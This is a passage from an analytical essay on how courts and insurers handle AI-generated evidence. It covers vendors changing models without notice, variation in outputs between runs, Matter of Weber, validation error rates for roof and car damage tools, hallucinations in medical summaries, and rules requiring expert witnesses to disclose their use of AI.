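Vendors can also change a model, or the software and hardware around it, without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of its reply. They identified 37 suspected changes across 29 services, none of them among OpenAI's 19. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give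 details and two did not reply. The count is an estimate, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware and no provider confirmed a change. The results still suggest that a version name in a claim file may not fully identify the system. An insurer could run a few fixed test prompts every day and keep the replies, which would at least help date a change.

Vendors eventually withdraw old model versions. After that, the saved output is the only evidence of what the model produced, unless the weights are public and someone kept a copy.

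### How much the answers vary

Differences in a model's wording between runs rarely matter to a claim, but its conclusion can also change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 questions from federal appeals in which the judges had disagreed, and asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 was inconsistent about which party should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The researchers chose hard cases, so answers to routine coverage questions would probably vary less, but an exclusion that two competent lawyers read differently is a similarly hard case. Newer models may be more consistent. Anthropic and Google have since withdrawn the versions in the study, so that part of it cannot be repeated through their services.

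Khatchadourian and Franco ran each of their tasks 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical answers every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 12.5% consistency, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. They conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, but five models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in how providers run each one, and one of the two consistent models is IBM's own. Their main measure also counted a single changed character as a mismatch, so it doesn't show how often a dollar figure would have changed.

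A model's accuracy can vary with the hardware and batch size used to run it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the highest-scoring token. In the worst case, a small reasoning model's accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. On a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation, but it needs more memory and time.

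The variation is greatest where the choice of token is least certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A record should therefore include these probabilities when the vendor supplies them, because they show which words could easily have been different. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace supplied them.

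An expert can also run the prompt repeatedly before relying on an answer, and keep every output. If 20 independent runs all produce "wear", the chance of a different answer on another run is probably below about 14%, at 95% confidence. This measures only consistency, because the model could be wrong all 20 times. Image classifiers like the one in the roof case normally involve no sampling, so their scores should barely change between runs of the same version, but a score of 0.7999 could still become 0.8001 on another chip and cross the 0.8 threshold.

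### Matter of Weber

The best-known ruling about an expert who kept no such record is *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a family trust dispute in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York. Susan Weber, trustee for her nephew Owen, kept a house the trust owned on Cat Island in the Bahamas until January 2022, then sold it for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money, and his expert, Charles Ranson, calculated how much Owen had lost.

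Partway through the hearing, Ranson prepared a supplemental damages report. It assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000 to invest, and used the performance of a Vanguard index fund to estimate what that money would have earned. Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model. He could not recall what he had typed, identify Copilot's sources, or explain how it reached its answer. No one testified about whether its figures allowed for fund fees or taxes.

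The judge then asked Copilot on a court computer what $250,000 invested in the same fund on December 31, 2004 would be worth on January 31, 2021. It gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's number. Two other court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge accepted that the differences were not large but wrote that any variation "calls into question the reliability and accuracy of Copilot" as a source of evidence.

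The three figures differ by only about 0.3%. The test shows that Copilot's answer was not exactly repeatable, but it does little to establish accuracy, because all three figures could be wrong by far more than that. An ordinary calculation from the fund's published returns would have been a better check. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and took its advice to consult experts as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. Copilot's replies are generated text, so they are weak evidence of how well it calculates.

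Ranson insisted that using AI to draft expert reports was generally accepted among fiduciary experts, but he could not name a publication that supported this. New York follows *Frye*, so general acceptance mattered. The court held that counsel must disclose the use of AI before introducing AI-generated evidence, which should first undergo a *Frye* hearing.

Owen lost mainly for reasons other than Copilot. The court admitted both of Ranson's reports over objection but refused to credit them. His calculations started more than three years before the trust owned the house, ignored the house's actual sale price, and replaced the analysis he himself called the industry standard with a cheaper one. The court also found no breach of duty, so it didn't need to calculate damages. Other courts can treat the AI passage as a side comment by a county-level court, and the disclosure rule, which concerns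 evidence "generated by" AI, may not cover a mere cross-check.

In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman agrees that the prompts should have been disclosed but sees no need for a special AI rule. He points out that an expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet has to show the spreadsheet, and that the same duty covers a chatbot. This seems right, but a saved spreadsheet still contains its formulas a year later, while a chatbot may not give the same answer twice, so the expert has to save the exchange when it happens.

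### A model record for one repair estimate

The record below is invented. In it, the insurer in the roof case uses an image classifier to find the damage and a language model to draft the written explanation.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | Estimate hail damage to a 3,000-square-foot tile roof |
| Source files | 40 photographs that the field inspector took on June 9, 2026. A separate file lists their hashes, and its own hash begins 7c1e90b4. No photograph shows the north slope. |
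| Image model | Vendor's roof classifier, version 4.2.1. Threshold for hail: 0.80. The vendor has supplied no test results for tile. |
| Run 1 | June 10, 14:02 UTC. 38 photographs; 188 square feet; $5,640. The adjuster discarded it because two photographs had failed to upload. |
| Run 2 | June 10, 14:11 UTC. 40 photographs; 200 square feet. Every label and score is attached. |
| Price | $30 per square foot, from the price list of June 1, 2026. 200 × $30 = $6,000. |
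| Language model | Vendor's name for the model, with its dated version. Temperature 0. |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text attached |
| User prompt | "List the evidence for hail and the evidence for wear. Name any part of the roof that the photographs do not show." |
| Retrieved documents | The policy's wear exclusion; the insurer's tile repair guide, 2025 edition |
| Drafts | Two, both attached, with times. The adjuster discarded the first because it gave a hailstone size that appears in no source. |
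| Human edits | The reviewer deleted "all slopes inspected" and added "north slope not photographed". The amount did not change. |
| Reviewer | D. Shah, licensed adjuster, June 10, 15:20 to 15:46 UTC. Opened 14 photographs, including all six with scores from 0.75 to 0.85, and agreed with those six labels. |
| Reasons and decision | The visible cracks match the labels. Accept $6,000 for the slopes in the photographs and inspect the north slope before deciding the rest. |

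The homeowner's engineer can learn from this record that two photographs added 12 square feet and $360, that nobody has shown the classifier works on tile, and that the reviewer looked at barely a third of the photographs. The engineer can also inspect the north slope and check the labels closest to the threshold. Some of these entries are awkward for the insurer, but they also show that the adjuster replaced the first run because of a technical fault and that the second run raised the estimate.

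A homeowner who uses a public chatbot can keep a simpler record: the original photographs, the whole conversation with its date, the model name shown on the screen, and a list of anything the owner later corrected.

### Legal duties to keep records

US insurance law rarely prescribes a record in this detail. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, issued in December 2023 and adopted by more than twenty states, calls for each insurer to have a written program governing its AI systems. The program should cover an inventory of predictive models, the origin and quality of their data, testing, and record retention. The bulletin also lists reproducibility, traceability and model drift as things to assess where appropriate. During an investigation or examination, regulators may ask for this documentation, along with contracts and audits concerning outside vendors. Most of it describes a system as a whole,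 so an insurer could produce a thorough inventory and still be unable to say which prompt preceded a particular denial.

Rules about claim files apply more directly to individual decisions. California's fair claims regulations require files detailed enough to reconstruct the important events and their dates, and insurers must keep them for the current year and the previous four. The regulations predate language models and don't mention prompts, but a regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can reconstruct an AI-assisted denial without the prompts.

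The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies the minimum contents of the logs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the identity of the people who verified a match, but there is no equivalent requirement for insurance.

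Providers (the companies that develop or market the systems) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that the same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems. These can include insurers. Six months is short for a dispute, because the standard US homeowners form gives the owner two years to sue.

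These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that they apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in its Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not list property claims, so software that only estimates roof damage would ordinarily fall outside these rules. Except for systems intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

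A party that reasonably expects litigation has a separate duty to preserve relevant material, and its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion. In an insurance dispute, this duty may begin long before anyone files suit, for instance when the owner's lawyer writes to contest a denial. The insurer should then contact its software vendor at once, because the vendor may delete prompts and outputs on its own schedule. The owner has the same duty, which can extend to chatbot conversations about the damaged belongings.

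In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. The judge may order measures to cure any harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. An insurer that lost an AI output might argue that it can run the prompt again, but measurements showing that language models can give different outputs for the same prompt weaken that argument. The rule does not help an owner if the software never recorded the prompt, because it covers only information that existed and was then lost.

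### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The privacy objection is strongest for health claims. A prompt may contain ten years of someone's medical history, and logging it creates another place from which the data can leak. The AI Act makes its six-month minimum subject to data protection law for this reason. Insurers can reduce the risk by storing a hash and the location of each medical file instead of a second copy, limiting who can open the log, and deleting it once the deadline for suing has passed, unless a litigation hold applies. They can't remove the risk entirely, because the outputs also contain medical details, and a summary without those details is of little use to an expert looking for errors.

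Vendors object that system prompts, thresholds and model details are trade secrets. This objection mainly concerns who may see the record, which a court can control with a protective order. The rules on what experts must disclose are a separate matter. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for not keeping the record. A vendor can store the confidential parts itself and give the insurer a version number and a hash, so both sides can later confirm that the vendor has produced the right material. The insurer needs to secure this in the contract before any dispute arises, because otherwise the vendor may have kept no record or may refuse to search for one.

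A basic record costs much less than exact reproducibility. Text logs take up little space, the photographs are already in the claim file, and software can capture times, versions and settings automatically. Exact reproducibility added about 60% to the running time in the Thinking Machines test, and an insurer would also have to keep old models and compatible hardware for years. That is hard to justify for a $6,000 estimate when a saved output and a second inspection would settle most questions. Writing down the reviewer's reasons takes staff time on every file, so an insurer might reasonably ask for a full explanation only when it reduces or denies a claim and accept a line or two when it pays in full.

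## Measuring how often the tool is wrong

An expert with a complete record of the roof estimate could retrace the $6,000 figure but still would not know how often the classifier mistakes wear for hail damage. A validation study is the most direct way to measure that error rate, so an insurer that has to prove its method reliable under Rule 702 will want a good one. But published tests of claims software are scarce, and a figure such as "95% accurate" can mean several things.

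### How to run the test

The testers first have to decide what the tool should find. "Hail damage" is too vague for the roof dispute, because the owner is claiming for this storm and not for one six years ago. Moody's, which sells hail models to insurers, reports from internal research that over 25% of homes in hail-prone areas have undetected hail damage. If that figure is roughly right, a classifier could identify hail marks correctly on many roofs and still be wrong about whether this storm caused them. Images from before and after a storm could help separate old deterioration from new damage, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) suggests.

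The test roofs should resemble the disputed one in material, age, slope and the way they were photographed. They should include undamaged roofs and roofs with ordinary wear, ideally drawn at random from real claims. Almost any tool will do well on a collection of only obvious hail strikes and spotless roofs.

Someone has to establish the right answer for each roof without seeing the tool's output. Two roofers could inspect the tiles independently, and a third could settle their disagreements. They need to inspect the roofs the tool cleared as well as those it flagged. An insurer's ordinary files rarely cover both groups, because people mostly inspect flagged or disputed roofs, so damage the tool missed on the uninspected roofs isn't counted. Reversal rates on appeal have a similar gap, since they cover only the denials that someone appealed.

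The testers should run the version that produced the disputed result, at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more damage but also raises more false alarms, so an error rate measured at 0.9 is a poor guide to the error rate at 0.8. With a language model, they also need to use the same prompts. *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) quotes Timothy Wieneke, who runs a claims services company, as saying that the right prompts can halve or triple an AI estimate for the same work.

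Finally, the testers count each type of error separately, because missed damage costs the owner money and a false alarm costs the insurer. For dollar figures, they should report the direction of the errors as well as their average size. A tool that is $500 too high on half the roofs and $500 too low on the rest has the same average error size as one that is $500 too low on every roof, but only the second would consistently leave owners underpaid. These figures describe the tool alone, and testers would need a different test to measure how many of its errors a human reviewer would catch.

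### What a hail flag is worth

Three measures describe a tool that either flags a roof as damaged or clears it. Sensitivity is the share of damaged roofs that it flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged roofs that it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged roofs that are damaged.

Sensitivity = damaged roofs flagged / all damaged roofs

Specificity = undamaged roofs cleared / all undamaged roofs

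Positive predictive value = damaged roofs flagged / all roofs flagged

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and an insurer runs it on 1,000 roofs, of which hail has damaged 100. The tool flags 90 of the damaged roofs and 90 of the 900 undamaged ones, so only half of its flags are right. If hail has damaged 500 of the 1,000 roofs, 90% of the same tool's flags are right.

| | 100 roofs damaged | 500 roofs damaged |
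|---|---|---|
| Damaged roofs flagged | 90 | 450 |
| Undamaged roofs flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Damaged roofs missed | 10 | 50 |
| Undamaged roofs cleared | 810 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 90% |
| Share of clearances that are right | 98.8% | 90% |

The tool is right about 900 roofs in each group, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for either group. In the first group, a program that cleared every roof without looking at it would also be 90% accurate.

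In general, if *p* is the share of roofs that are damaged:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

An expert who testifies that the tool's 90% accuracy means a 90% chance that hail damaged this house is assuming that half of all comparable roofs are damaged. If the true share is one in ten, a flagged roof is equally likely to be damaged or undamaged, and an owner with no other evidence has not shown that damage is more likely than not. The parties may then argue about which roofs are comparable. The owner will point to neighbours' damaged roofs and to radar showing large hail over the street, while the insurer may prefer a figure for the whole county.

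A flag from this tool multiplies the odds of damage by nine, which is the 90% detection rate divided by the 10% false-alarm rate. An expert can apply that factor to the odds based on other evidence, as long as that evidence is independent of the tool. Results from a second classifier run on the same blurred photographs are not independent, and neither is the opinion of an engineer who has looked only at the tiles the tool marked.

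The problem is worse for fraud scores because fraud is less common than hail damage after a storm. If 2% of claims were fraudulent and a fraud model had the same sensitivity and specificity, only 16% of the claims it flagged would be fraudulent.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a tool finds 90 of 100 damaged roofs, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 83% to 94%. If only ten of those roofs were tile and the tool found nine of them, the interval for tile roofs is about 60% to 98%.

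### Car damage from photographs

There appears to be no published independent test of the commercial tools that price car damage from photographs. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) is the closest recent research. It used a public set of more than 4,000 photographs on which people had outlined the damage. A small open model named the type of damage correctly 87.3% of the time, but when asked to locate the damage, it reported damage in reflections and missed long scratches.

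The researchers then had a larger model write 100 damage reports under each of three conditions, and counted a report as wrong if it asserted damage that the human outlines did not support. The model got 92% of the reports wrong when given only the claimant's description, and 78% wrong when given only the photograph. It got 31% wrong when given the photograph, an overlay marking the damage and a written damage summary. But the overlay came from the same human outlines used to judge the reports, so 31% is probably close to the best this model could do.

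The Northeastern University researchers were testing their own design, and both models are much weaker than the best current ones. Every car in the sample was damaged, so the test doesn't show how often a model would report damage on an intact car.

Vendors publish a different kind of figure. In *How to Put the AI in REPAIR*, Fincher (2025), a vice president at CCC, a large supplier of estimating software, writes that the company's AI produces on average 82% of the final estimate amount. This figure measures how much of the AI's draft remains after an estimator has edited it. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the estimator starts from the draft and the repair shop may find more damage once it takes the car apart.

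Damage discovered after the first estimate would make a better reference standard. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Act No. 32 (2023) Study* (2025) found that photographs often do not show the full extent of the damage, and that supplements, which are requests for money to cover repairs missing from the first estimate, have become more common since insurers began relying on photographs. Repair shops told the department that 95% of repairs need a supplement, on average, while insurers reported only a slight increase since 2018.

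In Collision Repair's 2026 *Reader Survey* of senior figures in the Canadian industry, 96% of respondents said that insurers' estimates need changes. Repair shops have a financial interest in this question, and only 25 of the more than 140 shops that the Vermont department approached replied. Neither survey separated software estimates from human ones, so these percentages can't be used as AI error rates.

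### Roofs from the air

Independent tests of commercial hail tools also appear to be missing. Jergler reports Wieneke's claim that his experimental tool was about 90–95% accurate on roofs, but does not say what the tool's results were compared with. Claims Journal's *CAPE Analytics and Canopy Weather Launch New ‘Hail Roof Damage Rating’* (2022) gives a vendor's figure of over 96%, but that is for predicting which claims an insurer could process automatically, not for finding hail damage on a particular roof. Eagleview (2025) announced that its drone software can distinguish hail damage from other anomalies.

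Some vendors do not guarantee their data. The sample of Verisk's *Benchmark® Hail History Report* (2026) disclaims any warranty about its "completeness, currency, accuracy, or predictive value". The disclaimer mainly limits the company's liability and does not show that the report is wrong, but an insurer that offers the report as proof should expect the other side to quote the disclaimer.

The most detailed recent research is on wind damage. In *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on aerial images of Joplin, Missouri, taken days after the 2011 tornado. The National Science Foundation and Texas Tech University, where most of the team works, supported the research. The team tested the model on 81 image tiles, each about 250 metres across. Two people had marked the damage on these tiles by hand, and a third had reviewed their work. On average,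 the model's estimate of the damaged share of the roofs in a tile differed from the human figure by 6.66%, and its estimate of the damaged area differed by 27.69%.

The 6.66% figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because in 47 of the 81 tiles all the roof area that people could assess was damaged. On the other 34 tiles, the average difference was 14.64%. A tile can contain many houses, so an overestimate on one can cancel an underestimate on another, and the study gives no error rate for individual roofs. It also gives no false-alarm rate for undamaged neighbourhoods, since every test tile contained damage. Each pixel covers 35 centimetres, which is far too coarse to show a hail strike.

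Drones photograph roofs from much closer. *TileNet* (2026), a system for finding defects on flat roofs, reached over 92% accuracy in its developers' own test, but that result is little evidence of how accurately it would detect hail damage on a sloping tile roof.

### Summaries of medical records

Researchers have tested medical summaries more thoroughly, though mostly those meant for doctors rather than those insurers use to decide claims. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 randomly chosen emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Two emergency physicians in training independently compared each summary with the original note. They found no errors in 33% of the summaries, but found hallucinations in 42%, relevant omissions in 47% and other inaccuracies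 in 10%.

These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the model dates from 2023 and because, in 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers categorised, it had filled in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy. That would not happen with a complete record. A senior physician rated most of the errors as having little potential to harm the patient, but an insurer might rank them differently. For example, one summary called the patient a former smoker, when the note described a former drinker who had never smoked.

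In other studies, omissions outnumber hallucinations by a wider margin. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego on 147 summaries by a tool from Epic, a major supplier of medical records software. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. These counts are not error rates, because the physicians gave feedback without checking each summary against a fixed list, and missing facts are harder to notice than false ones. The tool also ran on a 2023 model that could process only a few notes at once, a limit that newer models have largely removed.

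The number of omissions that a test finds depends heavily on how the testers look for them. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches for omissions and tests it on 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the program's ten strongest candidates for each summary, and for 24 summaries both confirmed at least one meaningful omission. When a general language model proposed the candidates instead, they did so for only 12. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls AI graders' tendency to miss omissions "omission blindness". A vendor that has one language model grade another's summaries will therefore probably report too few omissions. The clinicians also disagreed often. At least one accepted 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, but both accepted only 71.

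Published hallucination rates run from 1–2% to 42%, as *CARE* (2026) notes, partly because researchers count different things. The low figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were hallucinated, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Someone who relies on a whole summary needs the rate per summary, which can be higher. Kahl and colleagues report that the study covered 450 notes, which works out to about 29 sentences per note. If the hallucinations were scattered at random, about a third of the notes would contain at least one.

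The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports a test by the developers of a fact-checking system, in which two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries clinically accurate. Clinical accuracy is an easier standard to meet than having no errors.

People make mistakes too, so a fair test includes summaries that people wrote. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases.

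### How a good score can mislead

A tool that does well on its test cases can still do badly on the disputed one. Sun and colleagues applied their Joplin model to images of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, and it misclassified terraces and other surfaces as roof in all 45 test tiles. Retraining on fewer than 100 labelled local tiles cut the average error in damaged area by 87%, but some large errors remained. In one tile, people marked 52.1% of the roof area as damaged, while the retrained model's estimate was 30.7%.

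The answers used to test a tool may also be wrong. Vendors often compare a tool's estimates with adjusters' past estimates, because insurers have millions of them, but a tool trained on low estimates will reproduce them and still score well. Claims Journal's *Lower Pricing Made Up 85% of the Estimate Gap* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that disputed property claims typically settled at 1.41 times the insurer's figure. At that ratio, a tool that matched the insurer's estimate exactly would be 29% below the settlement. Settlements aren't necessarily accurate either, and disputed claims aren't typical. If the article is right that most of the gap came from prices, even a perfect test of damage detection would miss the main source of disagreement.

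Test cases that the model saw in training inflate its score as well. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test photographs were also in the training data, and the tool gets all of those right but only 80% of the rest. It will score 86%, although its accuracy on new photographs is 80%. This can happen by accident when a developer shuffles the photographs and some pictures of a roof end up in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping each roof in one set prevents this, and keeping each storm in one set is better. The Joplin test used separate tiles, but they came from the same storm and the same city as the training tiles.

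A vendor that tests its own product chooses the cases, the threshold and the definition of accuracy, and it can withhold a poor result. Its figure may still be accurate. If the vendor fixes its method in advance and hands over the test cases with the result, the other side can check the figure, and an expert can, for example, recalculate the error rate for tile roofs alone.

### Testing a secret model from outside

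If a vendor keeps its model's weights, code and training data secret, an opponent can test the model only from outside, by submitting photographs and comparing the outputs with known answers. This is arguably enough, because an error rate describes only a model's outputs. Doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, because studies have measured how often those tests are wrong. Similarly, an opponent could estimate a classifier's error rate on tile roofs by running it on photographs of a few hundred roofs that someone has inspected, but nobody could work out that rate by reading the model's millions of weights.

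Critics reply that the outside tester must take too much on trust. The vendor may have trained the model on the test photographs, or the version the tester can access may differ from the one used to price the claim. With a language model, the tester may not have the insurer's system prompt. A test also covers only the kinds of cases somebody thought to include. If 300 test roofs produce no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1%, and all the errors might involve one unusual type of tile. An engineer with access to the training data could check whether it contains any roofs of that type.

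In the criminal case *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let the defence examine the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order, even though validation studies of the program had been published.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the vendor cooperates. The tester can use photographs taken after the vendor finished building the version in question, so the model cannot have been trained on them. The vendor can confirm the version and supply the system prompt and a description of the training data under a protective order. Such a test can give a sound average error rate for tile roofs. It cannot show why the classifier labelled these particular cracks as wear, and if the case depends on that, someone will have to examine the model or inspect the roof in person.

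## What experts must disclose about their use of AI

An opponent must know that an expert used AI before asking which model it was and how often it errs. Few courts have a specific rule on disclosing AI use yet. England is considering one, New South Wales has a strict one, and US federal courts apply a general rule on expert reports that predates chatbots. In a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a British company that trains expert witnesses, 20% of respondents had used AI in their expert witness work. *AI - the expectations for expert witnesses*, by Kennedys, a law firm that acts for insurers, reports that 89% wanted guidance and attributes the low uptake to fear of criticism. That fear may also keep experts from admitting AI use in a survey, so the true share could be higher.

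### Whether the expert may use AI at all

The expert should first check the contract. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* explains that under the Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which is not specific to any country, an expert may not use AI if the client's terms or a regulator forbid it, or if doing so would delegate the opinion itself to AI. The guidance classes other uses as high or low risk. High-risk uses, which include analysing data and writing content for the report, call for close human oversight and openness. A roofing engineer's image classifier belongs in the high-risk group because it analyses data on which the opinion depends, even though the engineer may think of it as a measuring tool.

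According to the Expert Witness Institute, Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, told a 2026 conference that experts may use AI for parts of a report but not to produce the whole. The proportion written by AI is only a rough guide to whether its use is acceptable, since an expert could write nineteen pages unaided and use a chatbot to write the paragraph on causation.

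The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires experts to get its permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. Its practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, has been in force since February 2025. The expert's application must explain the proposed use, the program and the expected benefit. If the judge agrees, the report must still identify the parts that relied on AI, name the program and version, and attach a record of its use, such as the prompts and settings. Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports* ranks these requirements among the most cautious in the world.

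The note does not cover software that only corrects spelling, transcribes, translates or formats, or search engines that return a list of websites. It covers only *generative* AI, meaning systems that create new content. An engineer could therefore argue that using a classifier to label roof tiles needs no permission, although asking a chatbot to describe the same tiles for the report would need it. In the roof dispute, the classifier affects the amount far more than the chatbot's description would. The state's code of conduct for experts partly fills this gap by requiring them to report the tests and investigations they relied on.

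### Whom to tell first

The expert should tell the instructing lawyer before uploading anything to an AI tool. The lawyer may forbid the tool, or may know that a protective order covers some of the documents. In New South Wales the lawyer also needs time to apply for leave. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* describes the Academy's advice that experts disclose a use of AI if they are unsure how risky it is or what the lawyer's position is.

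Some lawyers will prefer that their experts not use AI. JD Supra's *New Question for Expert Witness*, a March 2025 US article, suggested that lawyers consider advising their experts against drafting with AI, because an opponent would eventually tell a jury that a machine had dictated the opinion. Giving that advice before the work starts is a reasonable tactical choice, but asking an expert who has already used AI to leave it out of the report is not. In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying the fee, and an expert asked to omit AI use can ask the judge for directions.

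### What to put in the report in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published its final report on AI and court documents on October 29, 2026. The report contains 15 recommendations. The table compares the main ones with the council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), issued in February.

| | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
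|---|---|---|
| Expert | Explain any use of AI beyond transcription and other administrative uses, and identify the tools | Declare AI use that generated or influenced the report's substantive content, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| Witness of fact | Lawyers declare that they did not use AI to prepare a trial statement | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the statement's substantive content |
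| Lawyers' own documents | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same, with no general duty to name the tools |

Between its February and October wordings, the council moved from asking experts what AI they used to asking what effect it had. Experts must give enough detail "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). An engineer who read articles suggested by a chatbot and found them useless would probably have had to declare this under the February wording, but not under the October one. The new test is narrower but harder to apply, because experts must judge whether AI influenced them, and people who rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion often don't notice.

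The February report listed transcription and spell checking among the uses that need no declaration. The October test exempts them only if they do not change the substance, and transcription sometimes does. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) raises the problem that nobody keeps the original audio when software transcribes social workers' notes. If a loss adjuster dictates "no impact marks on the south slope" and the software drops the "no", the adjuster may be unable to prove the mistake a year later.

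Witnesses of fact face a stricter rule than experts because the court wants their evidence in their own words. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports concerns from the consultation that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". An adjuster who describes what was on a roof is a witness of fact, and could not sign the declaration if a language model had written the description from the claim notes. An expert who did the same could disclose it and still give evidence.

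Lawyers would not make a general declaration about pleadings or written arguments, because they already answer to their regulators for accuracy. An insurer's solicitor could use a chatbot to draft the defence without telling anyone. Reed Smith reported that the consultation had shown strong agreement on this point by June. Weightmans (2026), another firm with insurer clients, thought the general direction should reassure insurers.

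None of this is binding yet. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would first have to draft a practice direction, which the Master of the Rolls would then make with a minister's agreement. The Expert Witness Institute notes that the final report also recommends adding good practice guidelines to the existing guidance for experts.

Existing rules partly cover experts' use of AI. Practice Direction 35 requires a report to give details of the material the expert relied on and to say who carried out any examination, measurement or test. An engineer who gives the damaged area as 200 square feet without mentioning that software measured it is arguably already in breach. In a November 2026 speech, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge and deputy chair of the council's working group, went further and told experts to be transparent about their AI use (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses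 to be transparent about AI use*). Her speech is not a rule, but an expert who ignores it will find that hard to justify to another judge.

According to Carson McDowell (2026), a practice direction published in Northern Ireland requires experts to declare at the start of a report that generative AI did not produce its substantive content "save as otherwise expressly stated". Experts who did use it must disclose as much about the nature and extent of that use as the court and the parties need to assess the report's reliability, independence and weight.

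### What to put in the report in US federal courts

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure does not mention AI. It requires an expert whom a party has hired to testify to prepare and sign a report containing:

- every opinion the expert will give, with the basis and reasons for it;
- the facts or data the expert considered;
- any exhibits that summarise or support the opinions;
- the expert's qualifications, including publications from the previous ten years;
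- the cases in which the expert testified during the previous four years; and
- the expert's pay.

The second item covers the most AI use. "Considered" is broader than "relied on", and the rule's drafters wanted courts to read "facts or data" broadly. If an engineer saw the classifier give 188 square feet on one run and 200 on a second, both results are arguably data the engineer considered, even if the opinion uses only the second. If the engineer blames wear because of the software's output, the first item requires the report to give that reason.

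A party usually has to disclose only the subject of the testimony and a summary of the facts and opinions when the witness is a staff adjuster who does not regularly testify for the insurer, or a doctor who treated the policyholder. An insurer could therefore disclose less about an AI estimate by having such an employee present it, though that invites the objections to unexplained software output that apply at trial. If a party leaves out information that Rule 26 requires, Rule 37 normally bars the party from using that information or witness, unless the omission was harmless or the party had a good reason for it.

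### What to hand over if asked

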